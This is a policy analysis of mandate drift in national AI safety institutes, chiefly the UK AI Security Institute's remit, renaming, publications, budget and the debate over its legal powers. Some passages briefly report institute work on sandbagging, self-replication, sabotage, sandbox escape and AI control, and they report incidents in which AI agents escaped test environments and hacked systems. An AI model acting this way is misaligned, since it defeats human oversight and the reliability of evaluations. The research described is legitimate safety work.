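# Mandate drift in national AI safety institutes: frontier risks and everyday harms

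## What AI safety institutes do and how to tell whether a mandate has drifted

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI and advises the state about it, usually without regulatory power. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Others followed quickly, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides the UK.

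The founding governments feared, among other things, catastrophic risk, meaning very large loss of life or control, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. Such dangers come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But much of the AI news since then has been about everyday harms, such as fraud, sexualised deepfakes, biased decisions and chatbots that damage their users' mental health. These harms already affect individuals in ordinary use, and they lead to complaints and questions to ministers. A minister may well ask the AI institute to help. If that happens often enough, the institute's staff end up working on different problems from the ones its founders had in mind.

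It is unclear how much mandate drift has happened and whether everyday harms are its main cause. Some institutes have moved toward security or industrial competition rather than everyday harms, and others had a broad remit from the start.

### From Bletchley to an international network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institutes back to April 2023, when the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced AI models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute, since renamed, inside the National Institute of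 Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Japan established an institute in February 2024. The early institutes had very unequal resources. By late 2024, the UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

Frontier risks and everyday harms were both concerns at the founding. At Bletchley, the participating governments, including China's, signed a declaration that emphasised frontier AI and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that the summit commissioned, notes that the signatories also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

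At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The members chose four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

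A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The official reason, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology, and ministers tied the change to public trust and the adoption of AI. Politics also played some part. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* reports that the UK and the US had proposed a new name before and the other members had rejected it. The network kept the same ten members, and it has since met in Seoul and published best practice on evaluation, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice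 and open questions in AI measurement* records. Testing was also already a priority in 2024. The renaming is good evidence that some governments no longer wanted to call the work "safety", but it does little to show that the work itself changed.

### Tests without powers

Testing is the core of what these bodies do. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, ministers planned evaluations in four areas:

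- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, acquire a weapon or run a large disinformation campaign.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, bias and discrimination, which evaluators would examine partly after release, from usage data and incident reports.
- **System safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards hold up against someone determined to break them.
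- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to stop it.

Institutes test models in different ways depending on the question. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* distinguishes four methods. Automated assessments run a model through sets of tasks and score the results. In red-teaming, experts attack the model to try to make it produce harmful output. Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Agent evaluations examine systems that act with some autonomy.

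Besides testing, the institutes do research and give advice. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The US centre drafted guidance for developers on managing misuse. Japan's institute, however, said it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on evaluations from elsewhere.

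AI safety institutes generally have no say over whether a model goes on sale. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. A regulator can investigate a company and order changes or fines. The exception in the network of institutes is the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act and also acts as the EU's institute internationally. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory powers has helped the other institutes stay small and expert, and avoid both much of the political conflict and the procedures that a body with coercive powers must follow to be fair.

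Most of the institutes see unreleased models only when developers agree. This has been so from the beginning, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, early access to their models. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's press release from Bletchley, presented the institute as Britain's part in a testing collaboration agreed with the companies. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the companies agreed because they expected tougher enforcement if they refused. Companies also have a reason to choose a government evaluator, which can draw on secret information, about weapons for instance, that no private tester has.

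Companies that give an institute access voluntarily can also withdraw it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed press reports that the White House had lifted a block on British testing of advanced American models. Access therefore depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants statutory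 powers to fill those gaps.

An institute's lack of powers can make mandate drift either less or more likely. An institute cannot order a company to take down a deepfake, so a minister who wants a quick remedy has to go to a regulator, and the institute may avoid the extra work. But where no statute fixes the institute's remit, a minister can change it with an announcement.

### What counts as drift, and where to look for it

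Mandate drift is a lasting shift in a body's mandate, work programme or resources away from its founding purpose. Political scientists use a similar term, bureaucratic drift, when an agency departs from what legislators wanted. Mandate drift also includes shifts that politicians order, and the term does not imply that a shift was wise or unwise.

Whether a mandate has drifted depends on the institute's founding purpose, which is often broader than people remember. The UK's founding paper included psychological impacts among its test areas and gave chatbots that encourage harmful actions as an example of existing harm. The early work was narrower. The UK evaluations that Araujo and colleagues list from May 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the breaking of safeguards, with no separate heading for societal impacts. A new UK team studying chatbots and mental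 health in 2026 would therefore be a clear change from the first year's tests, but it would still fit the purpose ministers set out in 2023. Because the answer depends on the point of comparison, it makes sense to look in three places and keep the results separate.

**Official texts**, such as laws, ministerial statements, founding documents and mission statements, are the easiest evidence to find, but they are also easy to change and often vague. In 2023 the UK institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Either description could cover testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or studying lonely teenagers. Changes in vocabulary also need to be read with caution. Rachovitsa treats the replacement of "societal impacts"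 by "societal resilience" on the institute's public pages as part of a retreat from safety. Rachovitsa may be right about the overall direction, but Araujo and colleagues quoted "societal resilience" from the institute's research page in 2024, before the institute became a security body.

**The work programme** is what a body does, which can be seen in its tests, publications, grants and job advertisements. This is better evidence, but much patchier. In late 2024 only the UK had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. Institutes may also have good reason to keep tests on weapons or hacking private, so a short publication list can mean either that the work has stopped or that it has become secret. Job advertisements help because they show what a body plans to work on long before any results appear.

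**Staff and money** are the hardest evidence to misrepresent and the hardest to obtain. Araujo and colleagues compiled the funding of seven institutes and similar bodies, but marked Japan's and France's as unclear, along with Singapore's current budget. Few governments publish how an institute divides its staff among types of risk.

The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. An institute moving toward everyday harms would test companion chatbots or deepfake tools, and recruit psychologists or child-protection specialists. Closer work with defence and intelligence agencies suggests a move toward security, especially if the institute stops studying bias at the same time. An institute moving toward industrial competition would work on standards that help domestic firms, compare domestic models with those of foreign rivals, and encourage businesses to adopt AI.

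These categories overlap, which causes much confusion. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are both security problems and catastrophic risks, so an institute can turn toward security and keep most of its original frontier work. But it might lose research on loss of control, which can happen without a hostile actor. Security can also include everyday harms. According to Kore and Dhawan, ministers included fraud and child sexual abuse in the UK institute's security remit. One therefore can't tell much from a label such as "security" without knowing which projects grew and which shrank.

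A mandate can also shift without an incident. Araujo and colleagues report that by 2024 some critics were complaining that the institutes neglected bias and fairness, and others that the attention to safety would hurt innovation. France had already reframed the summit it was to host as an "AI Action Summit". Bengio and colleagues instead narrowed the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose secretariat the UK institute shares with a Canadian research centre, to frontier risks. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a United Nations panel was to cover the broader concerns. They kept scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, so even a deliberate narrowing did not fully separate frontier risks from everyday harms.

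### How an incident could move an institute

If a chatbot turns out to have played some part in a violent crime, the case could change what an AI safety institute does. That change would take several steps, and the process can stop at any of them.

1. **Public attention.** Newspapers cover the case for weeks, the victims' families speak, and opposition politicians ask what the government's AI experts were doing.
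2. **A minister's request.** The minister asks the institute for a review or a round of tests. The request costs nothing and shows that the government is acting.
3. **Reassignment.** Nobody at the institute has this task as a job, so its director takes people off existing projects.
4. **Budget language.** When the next budget comes round, officials write the new task into the description of what the money is for. From then on somebody has to report on it every year.
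5. **Recruitment.** The institute advertises for specialists in the new field. Once in post, they propose further projects in it.

Up to the third step, everyone can go back to their old desks. The fourth and fifth are what make a shift last.

Research on American government gives some reason to expect this sequence. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways in which Congress can supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, as described in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, which takes considerable resources. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up a system in which citizens and interest groups watch agencies for them, and they step in when somebody complains. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains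 that this can work well because legislators get information with almost no effort of their own, and an agency that expects a complaint may behave well without one. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that congressional hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies' behaviour.

Overseers who rely on complaints may get a lopsided picture of an agency's errors. Cameron and Gordon illustrate this with an argument by the economist Canice Prendergast. Students protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the mark is too high, so a professor who relies on complaints hears about only one kind of error. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) shows formally that such lopsided information leads to lopsided political control, and so to biased and inconsistent regulation. *Delegation and the Regulation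 of Risk* argues that this bias arises when the signals reaching politicians are coarse compared with the problems the agency handles.

Victims of everyday AI harms can go to a newspaper or a member of parliament, but nobody can complain of an epidemic that has not happened. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release is a kind of police patrol, a slow and expensive search for problems nobody has reported. Ministers who respond mainly to alarms would tend to under-resource that work even if they thought it important.

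Two things weaken the argument. First, McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind complaints about an agency's own conduct, whereas an AI incident shows what a company's product did. People will blame the institute only if they believe it should have caught the problem. Second, frontier AI has begun to cause alarming incidents too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee refers to recent cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Incidents like these would push an institute back toward the risks it was founded to address.

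Fire alarms explain why a minister reacts, but not why the reaction would last after news coverage fades. Punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes suddenly, is more useful for explaining that. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) attributes this pattern to limited attention. A government can deal with thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to its own group of specialists, who make small adjustments out of public view. Occasionally an issue moves beyond its specialists and reaches the top of government, where leaders can handle only a few things at a time. Newcomers with a different view of the problem then rewrite the rules. The new rules and organisations stay after attention moves on.

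Their example is crime, which the US federal government did little about before the late 1960s. Then, during a period of urban riots, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After 1968 the three measures of attention stopped moving together. They do not claim to know which rose first, because each reinforced the others. They also warn that reaching the top of the agenda does not guarantee reform, since proposals are often weakened when decisions are made.

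The two theories lead to different expectations. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, class the fire-alarm model as self-correcting: an agency strays, somebody complains, and Congress pulls it back. After a punctuation, the agency does not return to its old position. For an AI institute, a review that reports after six months and then disbands fits self-correction, while a permanent team with its own budget line fits a punctuation. The two are indistinguishable in the first weeks, when each consists of a statement by a minister.

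In a second essay in the same 2006 paper, Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson find that public priorities pass more easily into decisions where institutions put up little resistance. A ministerial request meets almost no resistance, while a budget needs approval from a finance ministry and a legislature, so after an incident, an institute's official wording would probably change first and its budget last, if at all. These findings rest on decades of American data, however, and the oldest AI safety institute is three years old, so a "lasting" change at an institute can so far mean only one that has held for a year or two.

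### Why shares of staff mislead: an invented example

Calculating the share of staff who work on each area can give the wrong answer about mandate drift, even with an institute's full staff list. A hypothetical institute might have 50 staff, with 40 working on frontier risk and 10 on everything else.

| What happens | Total staff | Staff on frontier risk | Frontier share | Frontier work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
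| Starting point | 50 | 40 | 80% | – |
| The institute adds 20 posts for everyday harms | 70 | 40 | 57% | None |
| The institute moves 10 frontier staff to everyday harms | 50 | 30 | 60% | A quarter |
| The 10 staff on everything else leave | 40 | 40 | 100% | None |

Frontier risk's share of staff is lowest when the 20 new posts are added, but all 40 people still work on it. Moving 10 people leaves a slightly higher share but removes a quarter of the work. In the last row, the institute appears to have devoted itself entirely to frontier risk, but it does no more work on it than before. Head counts are also imperfect because they count a new graduate the same as the only person who can design a biology test.

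It also matters whether the finance ministry would have funded the 20 extra posts without the incident. If so, and if the institute had divided them in its old proportions, 16 would have gone to frontier risk. The incident then left the frontier side with 16 fewer posts than it would otherwise have had, and staff lists would not show the difference. If the ministry funded the posts only because of the incident, the frontier side lost nothing.

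## The United Kingdom: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The UK institute is the oldest of these bodies and has the longest public record, including a founding paper, a minister's letter about its change of name and a blog with almost a hundred posts. This record allows a comparison between what ministers told the institute to do and what its staff have published. In 2025 ministers removed bias from its remit, and critics feared that other harms to ordinary people would also be dropped. The institute has published more about everyday harms since then than it did before, but much more of its output is about loss of control and cyberattacks.

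### The remit of November 2023

Michelle Donelan, then the Conservative technology secretary, presented the founding paper to Parliament. "Some of these risks already manifest as harms to people today," she wrote in the foreword, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". The UK government used "AI safety" to mean preventing almost any harm from AI, "physical, psychological, social, or economic", whether it affected one person or the whole world. Ministers also reported that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences".

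This very wide field was limited mainly by the type of technology. The institute was to concentrate on the most advanced AI, but ministers also let it examine narrow (single-task) systems that could do a lot of harm. An algorithm that selects benefit claimants for investigation could arguably have qualified.

For the societal side of the work, ministers suggested tools to check training data for bias, research into the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create, and a process for the public to report harms from AI already in use. They expected the evaluators of societal impacts to build on the work of outside groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that later criticised the AI Safety Institute's renaming.

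The founding paper also allowed the institute to adjust its activities within its headline mission, and gave it the job of doing research that nobody else could or would do. A later minister could therefore argue that moving work on bias to another team was consistent with the paper.

The original scope also included "security", but in a narrower sense. In 2023 ministers defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks, and put weapons and cyberattacks under "misuse". By 2025 new ministers were using "security" for most of what the founding paper had called misuse, and for some ordinary crime.

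By then, the institute had carried out little of its societal programme. Its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 25 posts from before the renaming, only two of them mainly about effects on society. One reported a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like, and the other was a call for applications for research grants in "systemic AI safety". Most of the rest covered tests of dangerous capabilities, evaluation software, partnerships and the institute's own progress.

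### A new name in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

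The institute would not work on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle assigned those to other parts of the department. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance (checks that organisations are adopting AI safely). But he did not suggest that either programme would test frontier models for bias before release. The institute had rare access to unreleased models, so moving the subject elsewhere probably meant that nobody in government would examine those models for bias.

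Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team inside the institute to work directly with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crime and security problems. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Kyle's letter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included |
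| Loss of control | Included | Included, as risks from the models themselves |
| Fraud | Only as part of "cyber-criminality" | Included |
| Child sexual abuse | Not mentioned | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Psychological effects and manipulation | Included | Not mentioned |
| Privacy | Included | Not mentioned |

The new remit therefore covered some everyday harms as well as catastrophic risks. It dropped bias but explicitly included fraud and child sexual abuse, which ruin far more lives today than any AI-designed pathogen, and a team was assigned to work on them. Ministers now sorted harms by whether a criminal or a hostile state was behind them, so voice-cloning fraud counted as a security problem, while a hiring model that marks down women did not. Kyle did not mention psychological effects (see the last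 two rows of the table), so the institute remained free to study them.

In his explanation, Kyle cited public expectations of such a body and a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in AI capabilities relevant to national security. He also argued that Britain could not take full advantage of AI unless it dealt with the risks. He cited no scandal or attack, so his explanation does not fit the pattern of a minister reacting to a salient incident.

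The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the explicit removal of bias from the UK institute's remit and warned that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might now go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, also criticised the change. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, maintained that its focus had been on security from the start.

Hogarth had a good case about the institute's work, because hardly anything it had published dealt with discrimination. But the claim is wrong about the founding paper, which includes "systemic discrimination" among the things ministers wanted evaluators to investigate. The renaming therefore withdrew a commitment to study discrimination more than it ended existing work on it.

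The gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute worried about was still open a year and a half later. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, described the law as "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating regulation, and warned that people harmed by AI may get no redress. The committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, was most concerned about minority groups, and gave the example of prisoner profiling, which disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. The renaming is not to blame for the lack of redress, because the institute never had the power to provide it. The committee asked for an AI bill and a new regulator.

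### Loss of control stayed in the remit

In the last paragraphs of the letter, Kyle cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that "we cannot afford to ignore them." The letter thus already contradicted some press reports in February 2025, which took the new name to mean that the institute was also giving up on loss of control and would become a cybersecurity body.

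The institute's later work contradicts the reports more strongly. In April 2025, two months after Munich, the AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself without human help. The same month it published a paper on how to evaluate AI control, methods of keeping a system in check even if its goals are not what its makers intended. In October it released ControlArena, a software library for running control experiments. In November it reported alignment tests of three Claude models from the American company Anthropic, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

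Another project dealt with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so appears less capable than it is. The researchers evaluated ten detection methods using an auditing game, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Undetected sandbagging would make every other test the institute runs less reliable.

The institute expanded this work in 2026. It tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, built a benchmark for whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use on their own AI. In May it published a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee. After its own testing incident that summer, it investigated why a model had carried out an attack nobody had asked for.

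The institute's most prominent warning to date is about the same risk. Its letter to the prime minister of 29 November 2026, which the government released the next day as AI Security Institute (2026), deals with companies using AI to build their next models. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, read parts of it aloud to senior MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

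### What the institute has published since the renaming

The 72 posts listed on the blog between the renaming and 26 October 2026 give a rough measure of the work programme. The table counts each post once, under its main subject as given in its title and one-line summary. Posts about evaluation methods, software, partnerships or several risks at once share a separate row.

| Main subject of post | March–December 2025 | January–October 2026 | Total |
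|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse and attacks on models | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Everyday harms and effects on society | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and mixed subjects | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| **Total** | **31** | **41** | **72** |

Of the 47 posts about one clear risk, 35 are about frontier risks and 12 are about everyday harms or wider effects on society. Three of the 12 are about crime, including one on child sexual abuse material and one on fraud. Four are about how chatbots influence people. The other five cover grants for resilience research, the institute's plans in that field, a survey of how people use AI agents, a partnership on AI voices, and a pilot study of AI and productivity at work. None is about bias, so the institute has done what Kyle said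 it would on that point.

Some of these posts could have been classified differently. Posts about agents escaping from sandboxes or cheating in tests are counted under loss of control, although they are partly about the quality of testing. Persuasion is harder to place, because the founding paper listed it under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts. If all four posts on influence were counted as frontier risks, the number of posts on everyday harms would fall from 12 to 8.

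Even so, everyday harms and social effects have made up a larger share of posts since the renaming in February 2025, at about 17% compared with 8% before, when there were only two such posts. The frontier work grew at the same time. The institute appears to have widened its remit in the most benign way, by adding work on everyday harms without taking much away from its original subjects.

Within 2026, however, the institute's posts shifted toward frontier risks. It published no posts specifically about cyberattacks in the ten months after the renaming, but nine in the first ten months of 2026. Its latest post on an everyday subject, on 8 June, presented a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI. Of the 18 posts since then, five are about loss of control, three about cyberattacks, two about biology, and eight about methods and partnerships. During those months, AI agents got out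 of several companies' test environments, and the institute had an incident of its own. If incidents changed the work programme in 2026, they pushed it toward frontier risk.

A count of blog posts is still a crude measure. It counts a partnership announcement the same as a two-year study, and research published in October may have begun before the summer. Secrecy probably lowers the count for biology, since Kyle described close collaboration with the defence ministry's science laboratory in that area.

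The institute's list of research areas shows a similar mix. The AI Security Institute's public profile, *About*, gives seven examples: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. The first five concern frontier risk, and the last two concern effects on people and society. The list omits biology and chemistry as well as criminal misuse, so it isn't a complete list of the institute's teams.

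### Persuasion, emotional reliance and resilience

The institute's largest published experiment in this area, which appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025, set out to find what makes conversational AI politically persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their opinions before and after. Additional training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect on opinions by up to about half, and instructions in the prompt increased it by up to about a quarter. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and those claims were more often inaccurate.

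These results bear on both kinds of risk. A party that wants to win a by-election could use the same methods as a foreign government trying to destabilise a country. The institute lists the manipulation of humans under autonomy, as something a model might do to escape control. That may explain why influence research did well in an institute that no longer worked on bias. The institute's leadership probably helped too, since Chris Summerfield, one of its two research directors, also runs the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford.

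Other studies are closer to daily life. In September 2025 the institute reported a large study of how voters use chatbots to find political information. In April 2026 it found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear. Sycophancy can seriously harm a user in a mental health crisis, and a model that flatters its supervisors is also hard to supervise. The benchmark on whether systems disclose that they are AI covers five languages and includes both text and speech.

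The institute has also studied emotional reliance on AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported a survey in which about a third of UK adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction during the previous year. Kyle had neither asked the renamed institute for research on this everyday subject nor ruled it out. The survey measured how common such use is, but the institute has published no series of tests of whether particular products are safe for users such as a lonely 14-year-old.

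"Societal resilience" is the institute's term for a looser collection of work on how society can cope as AI spreads. Researchers have examined 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn what tasks people give agents. A partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, includes resilience research and tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. The institute is also studying the security and societal implications of voice AI with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices.

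The criminal misuse work began with a post in 2025 on how AI might enable future crimes. In December the institute described its work with government and outside experts to prevent the creation and spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In early 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text-based models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. The method resembles the institute's tests for weapons and hacking. Covering fraud required new scenarios and some new expertise, but little change to the institute itself.

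Ministers have dealt with the most visible everyday harms through legal bans rather than through the institute. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) took pride in a ban on using AI to create intimate images without consent and in the announcement of a social media ban for under-16s. When discussing the institute, Narayan instead praised its experts' understanding of advanced systems and gave it a leading part in technical standards.

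### Grants, budget and staff

The grants are heavily weighted toward frontier risk. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. The systemic safety programme, which funds research on resilience, made 20 awards in April 2025. It had offered up to £200,000 for each, so the awards totalled at most £4 million if it kept to that limit. By this estimate, alignment has almost seven times as much money. But part of the £27 million comes from partners outside the institute, so the ratio reflects what the institute and its partners could raise as well as what ministers wanted.

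The AI Security Institute says that, as of November 2026, it has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff as a whole. It also employs people in policy, operations and strategy, but gives no total. In May 2024 it reported a technical team of just over 30 researchers, so the team has at least roughly tripled in two and a half years. Staff also have priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

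HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for the institute. This is nearly twice its present annual budget, but the Treasury did not state the period it would cover. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. The Treasury tied the money to understanding AI capabilities and risks, testing new systems and developing technical standards, and did not mention fraud or children in connection with the institute.

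The same package also funds new organisations whose work is related to the institute's. The largest is an AI Biosecurity Lab, which gets £100 million to use AI to detect biological threats. A new centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure gets £70 million, and a national cyber defence programme gets £60 million. These may take over some of the institute's work or compete with it for the same few specialists. Research on AI and jobs gets £10 million a year, which the Treasury listed separately from the institute's funding, although the institute had carried out a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit.

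These figures don't break down the institute's staff by risk. The evidence on money is consistent with the count of posts. Both suggest that the institute's work has grown, mostly on frontier risks, and that a smaller set of projects on everyday harms has continued despite changes of name and prime minister.

Ministers have begun to describe the institute's founding purpose more narrowly than its founders did. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the government had established the institute to understand the most advanced systems, help developers with security and alignment before release, and give ministers independent evidence. The statement did not separately mention societal impacts, one of the four original test areas. By this narrower account, the institute's current work has hardly drifted from its original purpose.

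### The debate over legal powers

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The party repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that the government had introduced no such law by October 2026. Parliament had instead passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used that power either, but it gave everyday harms a route to binding rules before frontier risk had one.

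On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether frontier companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether existing incident-reporting requirements were adequate.

Narayan's statement to Parliament three days later was mostly about money and guidance. Narayan argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This is a reason not to rush into new law, but it doesn't address what happens if companies neglect those practices. Narayan also accepted that capabilities could advance faster than the methods of control, and promised to consider stronger protections in the country's cybersecurity rules. Later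 that month, in a letter to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

The institute then lost access to new models in a dispute with the White House. American officials wanted their own agencies to finish reviewing the models first, and the institute regained access after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount.

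By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, named the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a possible way to do this. Ministers would explore changes to the bill and the wider regime to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. They would also look at how to report serious incidents and near misses. The institute was to help plan the response to incidents involving AI agents, but ministers did not propose giving it a right to demand models.

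The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry the next day. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first hearing with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of four large developers, and finally the institute alongside senior officials. Later that month Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in Parliament's *The House* magazine, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

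The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November and found ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. They include the lack of a statutory power to obtain models, the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and the absence of mandatory incident reporting. The committee wants the government to decide what risks are acceptable, accountable to Parliament and informed by research. The institute could therefore gain a right to access models while someone else decided what to do about the results.

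Under an access power, companies could no longer refuse to take part, and the duty would also cover developers that have never volunteered. But the power would need a penalty behind it. The committee itself notes that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. In a dispute like September's, an American company would have to choose between a British law and a request from the White House, and it would probably follow the request unless Britain could bar the model from the British market.

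Enforcement powers would have drawbacks too. Companies may tell an adviser things they would not tell an enforcer, and the institute depends on conversations with developers about unfinished work. Its technical staff, many of whom could earn more in industry, might be less willing to prepare evidence for court. These drawbacks would be much smaller if the institute gained only a right of access than if it became a full regulator.

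Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest the institute should depend less on early access and support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check other companies' AI systems. The government has estimated this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute could turn Inspect, its testing software, into an industry standard and help define what checks critical infrastructure needs. They also propose research on verification and on ways to identify and trace AI agents. They acknowledge that the assurance role would go beyond a security research body's remit and would need a "conscious political decision", and they warn against overstretching the technical staff. Their plan would move the institute toward industrial policy, a separate aim from addressing either catastrophic risk or everyday harms.

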